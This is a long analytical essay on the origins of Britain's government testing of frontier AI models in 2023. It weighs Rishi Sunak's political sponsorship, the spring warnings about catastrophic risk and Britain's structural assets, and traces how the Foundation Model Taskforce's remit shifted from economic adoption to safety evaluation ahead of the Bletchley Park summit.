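# Why Britain built government testing of frontier AI in 2023: political leadership and concern about catastrophic risk

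## Britain's starting point and three possible explanations

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and checks how well their safeguards hold. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and took its present name in February 2025. The United States announced a similar body, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, within its Commerce Department in November 2023.

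By 2024 Britain had a larger government body for testing AI than the United States, even though the United States is far richer and most developers of the leading models are American. The British AI Safety Institute's technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, put the American institute's staff at around a dozen that October. They put its budget at $10 million, against £100 million for Britain's, but the American sum covered only 2024/2025 and the British sum had to last until 2030, so headcount is the safer comparison. They described what the new institutes did but left open why governments had set them up. Britain is a good case for studying that question because its government had almost nothing like these institutes at the start of 2023.

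### What it takes to test a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments at the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, used the term in roughly this sense. Their declaration covered models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the most capable models keep changing, a government that has learned to test one generation has to keep hiring and retooling for the next.

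An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described several kinds when it set out its approach in February 2024. Staff can put fixed sets of questions to many models and compare the scores, which gives a broad but shallow picture. In red-teaming, experts in a field such as biology or hacking work directly with a model and try to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies measure how much more a model would help someone with a harmful aim than existing tools such as internet search would. Agent evaluations give a model tools, such as a web browser, and measure how far it gets on a long task with little supervision. The institute wrote that it did not aim to designate any system as safe, and it left release decisions to the company.

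How thoroughly testers can examine a model depends on their access to it. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the parameters that let it "process inputs and generate outputs". Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and look inside it. Many leading developers keep the weights secret and let outsiders only send the model text and read its replies. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) explains that the weights would let a government examine a model more deeply than chatting with it would, while a link to a company's own computers might let that company watch the tests. Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. Testing before release matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody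 can recall them afterwards.

A government's evaluation capacity has five parts: staff, money, computing power, access to models and a mandate. None can replace another. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), for example, had money but still described experienced researchers as "some of the hardest people to hire in the world". Even a team that only uses other people's models needs computing power to retrain them or study their inner workings. Access depended on the companies, because no British law required them to provide it. The mandate is the official task, which for the British institute covers only testing, research and advice. The institute is not a regulator and cannot block a release.

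Different people also control these parts. A prime minister can supply money and a mandate more or less by deciding to, but he cannot order scarce researchers to accept a civil service salary or an American company to give his officials access to its unreleased model. An explanation that accounts for the budget may therefore still fail to explain how the government got the staff or the access.

### Britain in early 2023

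Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022 and created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023. As late as June, only one of its roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher.

Britain already had several AI policy units. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had promoted responsible uses of AI since 2018. An Office for Artificial Intelligence wrote strategy, and an AI Council of outside experts advised on it. Four regulators had shared information through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum since 2020, and the government had backed the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for data science and AI, since 2015. These bodies worked on ethics, adoption, research and coordination. AI companies tested their own frontier models for dangerous abilities, with some help from non-profits such as ARC Evals, which had examined systems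 for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

The idea of extreme risk from AI was also familiar in Westminster. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces British worry about catastrophic AI back to around 2012, when DeepMind, a London company, began to show striking results. The worry remained marginal in policy. In 2018 a House of Lords committee mentioned superintelligent machines only to conclude that the real risks were "far more mundane". In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, spoke to the UN General Assembly about "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed directly. A section at the end of the 2021 National AI Strategy proposed future work on catastrophic dangers.

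*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is the best record of the UK government's position just before it changed course. Ministers presented this white paper (a formal statement of policy) to Parliament on 29 March, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, who would apply five principles within their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. There would be no new regulator and, at first, no new law. The rules would apply to uses of AI rather than to the technology itself. Ministers thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, because they feared stifling innovation.

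A box on risk assessment lists existential risk, alongside biosecurity, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" dangers that a new central risk function would monitor. In the next paragraph, the UK government explains that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". Still, it conceded that researchers did not agree on how foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) worked or how capable they were. It raised the possibility of a duty to report models above a certain size, and asked whether regulators should share a team of AI experts. These ideas were fairly close to a proposal for a testing body, though nobody had yet combined them.

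The white paper has one paragraph on the Taskforce, whose job at that point was to build British capability in foundation models and make sure the country harnessed their benefits. The paragraph does not mention testing the models for danger. Eight months later the Taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. Any explanation has to account for that change of purpose as well as the timing and the funding.

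### Three explanations and what each predicts

Political sponsorship means that a leader uses personal time, authority, money and appointments to get something built. On this account, Britain has a testing body because Sunak wanted one. Ritchie and colleagues think his extensive Silicon Valley connections put him in a good position to respond to ChatGPT, and TIME calls him the institute's "chief political cheerleader".

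One possible explanation is risk salience, meaning how much decision-makers or the public are thinking about a danger at a given time. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, and prominent AI researchers warned publicly that spring. Perhaps any competent government would have reacted, and Sunak happened to be in office.

Structural factors are lasting national conditions: talent, security agencies, resident AI companies, market size and the form of government. Britain had DeepMind, although Google has owned it since 2014. According to the white paper, Britain ranked third in the world for AI publications and for number of AI companies. It also had GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, whose director soon joined the Taskforce's advisory board. But Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets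 and China's economic weight.

The explanations part company over when capacity should appear, how large it should be and what should happen once the leader has gone.

| Explanation | When capacity appears | How large it is | After the leader leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political sponsorship | Soon after a leader takes up the subject, even where national assets are modest | As large as the leader's commitment, and possibly out of scale with the country's AI industry | It shrinks, drifts to other purposes or loses influence, unless a successor adopts it |
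| Risk salience | After shocks and warnings, in many countries at about the same time | In step with the level of alarm | It lasts while the alarm lasts and fades when attention moves on, whoever governs |
| Structural factors | Where talent, agencies and companies already are, with little regard to who governs | In proportion to those assets, so largest in the United States | It carries on, because the conditions do |

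The American comparison seems to count against the structural account. Defenders of the account can reply that the form of government is itself a structural factor, and that a British prime minister with a majority in Parliament can fund a new unit faster than a president who needs Congress to appropriate the money. They can also argue that a large home industry might resist state testing as easily as assist it. Both replies are reasonable, but if resident companies can either increase or reduce testing capacity, the structural account fits almost any outcome. To make it useful, its defenders must state in advance which conditions matter and whether each increases or reduces capacity.

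Sponsorship and salience are also hard to separate because a prime minister's alarm about a danger is itself a case of salience, in the person who controls the most resources. Comparing Sunak with other leaders who heard the same warnings in the same months can help separate the two. If most of them built something comparable, salience explains the result. If they did little, what Sunak did with his office explains more of it.

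A public body's survival after its founder leaves would not by itself refute the sponsorship account. The body could survive because a successor likes it, because fear of AI has grown, or simply because it has staff, a budget line and civil servants who defend both. It would also matter who protected it and whether it kept the same job.

### How the causes can combine

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how subjects reach the agenda of the US federal government, offers a way to treat these seemingly rival explanations as parts of one process. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarises the argument. Problems, policies and politics develop as separate streams, and the textbook sequence, in which politicians spot a problem, officials work out solutions and politicians choose the best, seldom happens. Attention to a problem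 can shift overnight, often after a dramatic event, but a workable solution takes years to develop, so it usually has to exist before anyone important asks for it. The motive to act comes from politics, such as a new government, a shift in the national mood or a minister who enjoys fighting vested interests.

Major change becomes possible when the streams meet in a "policy window", a short period in which people attend to the problem, a solution is ready and those in power have reason to adopt it. Most windows close before anyone uses them. The people who use them are policy entrepreneurs, whom DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in changing the agenda. Often they have favoured a particular solution for years and have been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

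The British case fits easily into these terms. Risk salience belongs to the problem stream. Structural factors supply the policy stream with researchers and half-formed ideas, such as the Lords committee's 2018 suggestion that London host a global AI summit by the end of 2019. Sponsorship belongs to the politics stream, and a leader may also act as an entrepreneur. All three causes could be necessary, so it is useful to ask which was scarce. It may have been a willing leader, if many countries had the fear and several had the talent, or it may have been the talent, if many leaders were willing.

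Kingdon's framework fits this case a little too easily. Cairney and Zahariadis say it seems less suited to Britain than to the United States, since one British party can dominate Parliament and so control much of what Kingdon treated as separate. Even so, a review they cite found 53 British applications between 2000 and 2014. Cairney and Zahariadis also doubt whether researchers can identify the causal effect of each element while the framework remains a flexible metaphor. DeLeo and colleagues report a related complaint, that many applications lack rigour and define the key terms inconsistently. Kingdon also set out to explain how a subject gets onto the agenda, and other scholars have only later tried to extend the framework to whether an institution lasts, so his account helps explain 2023 much more than the years after Sunak.

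### What one country's history can show

In Britain, the possible causes emerged at almost the same time. Sunak took office in October 2022, ChatGPT was released a few weeks later, and the government created DSIT in February 2023. We can't observe what Britain would have done in spring 2023 under a different prime minister or without ChatGPT, so we can't determine from the British record alone how much each contributed.

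The British case can establish the order of events and who took which decision. The order matters because a cause has to come before its effect. If ministers committed the money before Sunak took an interest in extreme risk, his alarm cannot explain the money, though it may explain its new purpose. Conditions that barely changed between 2022 and 2023, such as the universities and the security agencies, may well explain why Britain could build government testing at all, but they cannot by themselves explain why it started when it did. The change of government in July 2024 allows a before-and-after comparison within one country. This is the closest the British case comes to a test, but it is imperfect because the models and the public mood were changing too. Further comparisons have to come from other countries.

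The sources have their own leanings. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the Taskforce, wrote its first progress report while answering to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, so he had good reason to thank them and to stress how little existed before he arrived. TIME based its account of a crucial Downing Street meeting on two unnamed people with knowledge of it. Choosing Britain also introduces bias, because people study cases where someone used an opportunity to act. A government in which an adviser pressed the same idea and failed would leave far fewer records.

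## How catastrophic AI risk reached the prime minister, January to June 2023

### Private warnings and public alarm

People in the British government began to hear warnings about AI, mostly in private, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reconstructs some of these conversations from dozens of interviews, mostly with people who asked not to be named.

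Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, told Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) carried huge risks. Some officials had been picturing chatbots that launch nuclear weapons. Hinton also took that risk seriously, but according to someone who was in the room, he was more worried about persuasion. He said Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol just by tweeting, and asked what a superintelligence might get people to do.

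Executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had told the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risks they might pose. Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur who became Sunak's adviser on AI, told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, about this and arranged for the British government to get the same briefing. In early 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sunak and played him a convincing voice deepfake. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI threatened human existence, though Dunn does not give the month.

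These dates are uncertain. Dunn writes that de Zoete arrived in Downing Street in 2022, but de Zoete's official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, lists him as the prime minister's adviser from 2023 to 2024 and as a Cabinet Office board member since 2020. But if Dunn is right about Altman's demonstration, Sunak saw a vivid example of what AI could do at about the time his ministers were finishing a white paper that proposed to leave it mostly alone.

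The alarm became public in the spring. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. *Preparing for Bletchley Park*, a London Futurists podcast episode from later that year, says GPT-4 drew startling comments from people who had previously said little about the future of AI. Later in March more than 1,000 researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause in AI development. They wrote that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*.

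In mid-April Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world around it. He thought a few companies were racing towards it with almost no democratic oversight, and he wanted governments to step in. Hogarth had invested in AI companies, including Anthropic. Two months later Sunak's government appointed him to run the Taskforce.

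### A taskforce for growth

Ministers first mentioned a taskforce in March, in an update to their foreign and security policy. On 24 April, a week after the cabinet had discussed AI, Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced £100 million to start it. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is the clearest evidence of what they wanted at that point.

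Ministers wanted "sovereign" capability, which Britain would hold for itself, and broad adoption of foundation models across the economy. The Taskforce would spend its funding on infrastructure for these models and on public service procurement, which would create openings for British firms. Ministers expected the first public service pilots within six months. They cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth, and gave examples from medicine and teaching.

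Ministers presented safety in the plan mainly as a way to increase adoption. The Taskforce would work with the industry on safe and reliable models so that businesses and the public would trust them enough to use them. Ministers hoped that Britain would become a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but they did not propose that officials should test companies' unreleased models or mention catastrophe or extinction.

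Donelan emphasised safety the most, calling safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop" and saying that the Taskforce would prioritise them. Her reason was again trust and adoption. The later institute tested whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which is different work from checking that it gives a hospital reliable answers.

TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024), a profile of an entrepreneur who advised Sunak, instead describes the Taskforce he helped design in spring 2023 as a body meant to lead AI safety research. TIME may have attributed the Taskforce's later purpose to its original design. Or some of the designers may have had safety in mind from the start, while the press office preferred to write about growth. But the plans for procurement and for pilots within six months look too specific to be a cover for something else.

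When ministers committed the money, borrowed the model of the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and arranged for the new unit to report directly to the prime minister, the unit's stated purpose was mainly economic. This makes fear of catastrophe a poor explanation for the original £100 million. Sunak's sponsorship and the excitement about ChatGPT explain it better.

### The Downing Street meeting of 24 May

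Sunak spoke publicly about AI risk before he met the heads of the leading AI companies as a group. According to LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023), he promised guardrails for AI on 18 May, when the threats under discussion were lost jobs and disinformation. He then raised AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan.

On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at Downing Street. Chloe Smith, who was covering Donelan's maternity leave as technology secretary, joined them. Their joint statement that day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Most of the statement covered guardrails, safety measures and international cooperation. They still presented the Taskforce mainly as a way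 to build capability and improve public services, but added in a single sentence near the end that it would "advance approaches to AI safety".

Accounts of the conversation disagree about who brought up the risks. TIME's unnamed sources describe a polite discussion of economic opportunities until Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about dangers. But Sunak said in Tools and Weapons' *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 podcast, that the three men had come to tell him that AI was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to get on top of the risks. He said he thought about it overnight and told his team the next day that they had to do something. He gave a similar account in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), recalling that the pace of development "was surprising even to them".

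Both versions could be partly true, since each side may have arrived meaning to raise the subject. Sunak's version gives him less credit for raising it than TIME's does, which counts somewhat in its favour because politicians rarely understate their own role. But his version also makes the AI companies look responsible, and he gave it three years later, as a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, to a host who is Microsoft's president.

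The dates in TIME's account also conflict. TIME reported that Sunak asked the three chief executives why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That description fits the extinction-risk statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, but the Center did not publish it until 30 May. When Sunak responded to it, he told broadcasters that he had met the chief executives "last week", so the meeting came first. Organisers usually gather signatures in advance, so the three may have signed before publication and Sunak may have known about it. Or TIME's informants may have merged two conversations. The joint statement does not mention the declaration, so the conflict remains unresolved.

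Accounts also differ on the origin of the Bletchley summit. TIME reports that Sunak used the meeting to invite the three to the summit, while Sunak says the meeting gave him the idea for it. He first mentioned a summit publicly when he visited Washington about two weeks later. That timing fits his version slightly better, although he could have raised the idea privately with his guests before announcing it.

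Whichever account is right, Sunak already knew of the risks before the 24 May meeting, because the companies had briefed his government months earlier. The meeting seems to have mattered because it made him want to act on them himself.

### From the extinction statement to London Tech Week

Signatories of the one-sentence statement of 30 May declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as Altman and Hassabis. CIO Dive, a trade publication, counted more than 300 signatories, including Amodei but nobody from Amazon. The statement included no probability, timescale or account of how extinction might happen, which made it easy for people who disagreed about those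 things to sign it.

Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that reports of an existential risk would concern people and that he wanted to reassure them. His policy on regulation had not changed. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023), published on 31 May, described the government as still "keenly light touch".

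A few days later Matt Clifford, a Sunak adviser who was helping to set up the Taskforce, made headlines by saying in an interview that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans". The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) quotes him as saying that people needed to know how to control these models, "because right now we don't". Clifford then tried to calm the reaction, writing that the short-term and long-term risks were real but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance", according to Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years warns Sunak adviser*.

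Sunak flew to Washington that week hoping to persuade President Biden that Britain should lead on international rules for AI. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote that talk of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" the prime minister into action, and judged that the trip had limited success. Sunak did come home with a summit to host. He recalled on the podcast that Biden had supported the idea, and that the hesitation came from his own government, where people doubted they could organise one in six months.

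Sunak opened London Tech Week on 12 June. TIME reports that he told the audience that AI's pioneers were warning of "the most extreme risks of all", and that leading on AI therefore meant leading on AI safety. He also announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models. In the UK government's preview of the speech, *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI*, he says he wants Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

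Sunak spoke about extinction more carefully than people later remembered. The London Futurists hosts wrote that he had described superintelligence as an existential risk in May, but the joint statement records only that he and the chief executives discussed such threats. When someone asked him on stage on 12 June whether he believed in an existential risk, he began with jobs and misuse. According to the Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he then turned to models that can do things their creators never foresaw, and to very significant risks "that some would call existential". He was reporting a fear that serious people held, without saying that he shared it.

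### How the Taskforce's job changed

Six days after the speech, the government announced Hogarth's appointment in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The announcement and the April press release describe the same unit, with the same name and funding.

| | 24 April 2023 | 18 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Build British capability in foundation models and spread their use | Lead AI safety research, while still pursuing the opportunities |
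| Work for the coming months | Pilots in public services | Safety research in time for the first global summit on AI safety |
| Reason for working on safety | Businesses and the public need trust before they adopt AI | AI carries risks that Britain should study and help to contain |
| Part played by AI companies | Industry experts work alongside government | Developers also give early or priority access to models, which helps to build evaluations |
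| Money | An initial £100 million | The same £100 million |

The change was partial. In June, ministers still spoke of growth and better public services, and they still wanted British capability in foundation models. But the description no longer included the pilots or the procurement, and evaluations appeared in it for the first time.

This took eight weeks. Britain's structural factors barely changed over that period, so they cannot explain the timing. The obvious possible explanations are that the warnings had multiplied and Sunak had taken up the subject. The government also faced a more mundane pressure, since it had just offered to host a summit on AI safety and needed some safety work to show there.

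By April 2023 Britain also had something close to the ready-made solution that Kingdon thought policy change needs. The Taskforce was funded, answered to the prime minister, and had no permanent chair or settled programme. Giving it a new task was far easier than winning money for a new safety body would have been. If the warnings had come a year earlier, before the Taskforce existed, Sunak might have left his successor little more than a speech.

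### Who made the case inside government

Clifford had an official role from the start. He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, and the April press release named him as interim adviser on the Taskforce to Sunak and Donelan. TIME's profile says he was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI firms. He set out to give government an established way of talking to such companies. Governments had this with one another, he told the magazine, but "until last year they didn't have that for OpenAI and Anthropic".

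De Zoete worked in Downing Street. He had previously worked closely with Dominic Cummings, later Boris Johnson's chief adviser, at the Department for Education and on the Vote Leave campaign (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). Dunn writes that he had also worked with Altman in Silicon Valley. According to his official biography, he led Britain's AI strategy, including the creation of the institute and the summit.

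Nitarshan Rajkumar, who is much less well known, was a technical expert who advised DSIT and its predecessor for two years. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported that when he left in 2024, Clifford said few people deserved more credit for Britain's progress in AI, and Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount" to make the institute happen. People are generous when a colleague leaves, so these tributes are weak evidence of exactly what he did, but they suggest that the outsiders near Sunak depended on at least one official who understood the technology.

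Donelan's part is harder to judge because she was on leave during the weeks when the Taskforce's purpose changed. Before that, she had launched the Taskforce and given safety its most prominent place in the April announcement. After her return, she presented the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) to Parliament, with a foreword that called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

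This small group may have had an easier time because nobody else was clearly in charge. According to Dunn, half a dozen AI and digital units were competing for money, staff and power, and none of them could tell another department what to do. With the rest of Whitehall divided, a few advisers the prime minister listened to could decide a lot among themselves. It is impossible to say how much each of them contributed, since most of the accounts come from the participants or their friends.

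Public opinion had little to do with catastrophic AI risk reaching the prime minister. In late 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 4,000 British adults on 17 particular uses of AI, such as cancer detection, driverless cars and facial recognition. The results, published in June 2023, showed that people liked many of these uses, and about six in ten said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. The survey was conducted before the warnings of spring 2023, so it doesn't show how many people came to fear extinction. But a government following the opinions it recorded would probably have legislated on everyday uses. Sunak declined to do that and funded research on frontier models instead.

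In spring 2023, the concern about AI risk that mattered was among scientists, company heads and a few people in Downing Street. In *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), Sunak says he wishes he had "spoken to the country more about the change that is coming".

### Why Sunak acted

Sunak says he acted because he believed the warnings. In *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it*, Sunak (2023) wrote that nothing in the foreseeable future would transform people's lives more than AI. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction-risk statement in full, though he described losing control of AI as a danger only "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He has kept working on the subject since leaving office. He told Elliott that a prime minister can get only a handful of personal priorities through the system and that AI should be one of them.

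Sunak's position on regulation has hardly changed since 2023, although some people doubt how deep his concern about AI risk went. In 2023 the New Statesman quoted him as saying that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". In November 2025 he told Olson that the right thing was not to regulate, and she concludes in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (2025) that his view has "softened considerably". He seems to have believed throughout that governments should understand the most capable models and be slow to make laws about them.

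A second explanation is that Britain needed a role in the world after Brexit. TelecomTV's *UK prime minister Sunak stakes claim to AI fame* treated the June speech as a search for good news by the leader of a "mid-sized country". A comment in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) was friendlier, and called it "something of a coup" that other countries let Britain lead so soon after the Brexit crisis. Dunn thinks Sunak could only bring other countries together to talk, because Google owned DeepMind and Britain had no leading model of its own. The need for a role explains the summit well, but it is a weaker explanation for a team of researchers who work mostly out of sight, unless Sunak thought other governments would listen only to a host with real expertise.

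Sunak was also open about wanting investment, and Computer Weekly quotes him in October saying that a Britain that led the world in safe AI would "attract even more of the new jobs and investment". The New Statesman read his whole strategy as an attempt to use light regulation and government money to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies.

Critics can easily allege that Sunak wanted a legacy, but this is hard to prove. His party was far behind in the polls in mid-2023, with an election due by January 2025, and he may well have wanted an achievement that would outlast him. That might explain his energy but not his choice of AI, since he could have sought a legacy in almost any subject.

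The timing helps to distinguish between these explanations. In April, ministers already wanted growth, investment and international standing, and they designed a fund for AI capability and adoption. The warnings and Sunak's response to them were new in May and June, so it seems likely that he was at least persuaded that the danger deserved serious work. But the warnings also created an opportunity for a diplomatic role that no other country had yet taken. If Sunak saw that conviction and political advantage both favoured the same course, he had no reason to ask which was motivating him.

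### The dispute over who influenced him

Critics argued in 2023 that the companies and their friends had set Britain's agenda. The Citizens, a campaigning non-profit, made this case in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) and in a Byline Times article, *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). The group pointed out that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Entrepreneur First, the company Clifford had co-founded and taken a sabbatical from. It also traced links between Taskforce members and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and whose donors have funded much of the research on extreme AI risk. David Krueger, a Taskforce researcher, had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to the movement. Paul Christiano, another member, had worked at OpenAI and had advised Open Philanthropy,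 a funder in the movement, when it gave OpenAI $30 million.

In their view, talk of future catastrophe suits large companies because it draws attention away from the harm their products do today and may lead to rules that keep out smaller rivals. Other critics, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, thought that an unelected adviser had too much say over policy and cared too much about existential threats. At a Royal Society event in October, according to Computer Weekly, a panel of experts said that the emphasis on such threats was taking attention away from existing harms.

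DSIT did not respond to Byline Times's request for comment, so this response to the criticisms draws on other sources. On conflicts of interest, the government required Hogarth to sell his personal holdings in foundation model companies, and The New York Times reports that he gave up his stake in Anthropic at great cost to himself. On the charge that the agenda was narrow, Clifford told a committee of MPs that he counted unacceptable bias as a safety risk, according to the UK Parliament transcript. An observer who had heard the worry about effective altruism before the summit found that the programme left plenty of room for other subjects, according to GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*.

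Safety was already the Taskforce's main subject when Krueger and Christiano joined under Hogarth, so their funding cannot explain the turn to safety in May and June. Clifford and Hassabis, who were both close to the decision, did have a financial tie in that period, but this does not show that the tie changed anyone's advice.

The companies also did not all want the same thing. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did influence Sunak, as he says himself. Whether that was improper depends largely on whether their warnings were sincere and well founded, because a government that wants to know about unreleased technology has to ask the people building it. The resulting arrangement suited the companies, which cooperated voluntarily and were bound by no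 new law. But ministers had already chosen this light-touch approach in the March white paper, two months before the three chief executives attended their Downing Street meeting.

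## Building the Taskforce, June to October 2023

When Ian Hogarth took over the Taskforce on 18 June 2023, he had £100 million, the prime minister's backing and a new instruction to study the dangers of frontier models, but only one researcher with experience of such models. The government wanted to show some results at the Bletchley Park summit, which opened 19 weeks later.

### Sunak's backing and its limits

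Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary, whereas the head of a new government unit would normally report to a senior official several steps below the prime minister. Hogarth could take a problem straight to Sunak, and officials who might have delayed him presumably knew it.

Sunak also released one of his own staff, Ollie Ilott, to the Taskforce. Ilott had led the prime minister's domestic private office, the civil servants who manage his papers, meetings and decisions on home affairs. He had earlier run COVID strategy at the Cabinet Office in the first part of the pandemic, and had managed civil servants working on Brexit. By September he was the Taskforce's director, in charge of its civil servants. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth thanked Sunak for releasing Ilott and admitted that he was still learning to speak "civil service" himself.

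Ilott may have helped the Taskforce as much as the reporting line did. Hogarth knew investors and AI researchers, but he had never had to get a contract or an appointment through Whitehall. Ilott had, and people in other departments knew he had just come from the prime minister's private office. His move is also good evidence of how much Sunak cared, because it is harder for a prime minister to lose a senior official from his own office than to give a speech about AI.

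Sunak did not exempt the Taskforce from the ordinary rules. It was part of DSIT, and DSIT's ministers answered for it in Parliament. Sarah Munby, the department's permanent secretary (its most senior official), was the accounting officer, which made her personally responsible for how the Taskforce used public money. Its spending went through the usual Treasury controls and into DSIT's accounts. Its appointees had to follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on the jobs people may take after leaving government.

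The formal link to the prime minister may not have lasted long. In May 2024 Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister, told the House of Lords that the successor institute reported directly to the technology secretary, and he did not mention the prime minister, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which republishes his answer. Camrose was describing the institute, not its chair, so this could be a difference of wording. If the reporting line did change, it changed while Sunak was still in office.

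### What it copied from the Vaccine Taskforce

Ministers said from the start that their model was the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who reported to the prime minister. The government promised Hogarth "the same agility and delegated authority" when it announced his appointment.

Like the Vaccine Taskforce, the AI Taskforce had a chair with a background in investment, a direct line to the prime minister, a mixture of officials and outsiders, and an urgent deadline. But it seems to have had less delegated authority. In their announcement, ministers wrote that Hogarth could "make decisions at pace", but they did not name a sum he could approve alone or a rule he could set aside. Less than three months later, Hogarth reported that the Taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government".

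The Vaccine Taskforce had also been in a much stronger bargaining position than Hogarth's. Drug companies wanted government orders, and it could place large ones before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Hogarth wanted to examine unreleased models, and the companies that owned them did not particularly need Britain's money. He could offer them useful research, a good relationship with a government that had chosen not to regulate them yet, and some of the prime minister's attention. That was enough to get promises of access, but no contract obliged the companies to provide it.

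### Following the £100 million

When the UK government announced the £100 million in April, it called the money "initial start-up funding" and did not say how many years it had to cover. Camrose called it start-up funding again in September, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The £100 million was therefore a total rather than an annual budget, and Araujo and colleagues understood that it had to last until 2030. Spread evenly over those seven years, it comes to about £14 million a year, but the unit began with one researcher and probably spent less than this average on staff in its first months.

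Some of the money came from other departments' budgets. In a memorandum on its budget for 2024–25, DSIT (2024) listed transfers from other departments in support of Sunak's April announcement. HM Treasury's *Central Government Supply Estimates 2023-24* (2024) records one of them, £500,000 from the culture department for the AI Taskforce. In the same year, DSIT gave the culture department £562,000 for its help with the summit. For 2024–25, DSIT recorded a £6.5 million rise in several departments' contributions to the institute. It counted this as capital spending, which at DSIT includes research and development.

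These sums are small, but ministers do not usually volunteer part of their budgets for a new unit in another department. Several did so for a project the prime minister had announced, which suggests that his backing helped, although the Treasury could also have arranged the transfers as a matter of routine.

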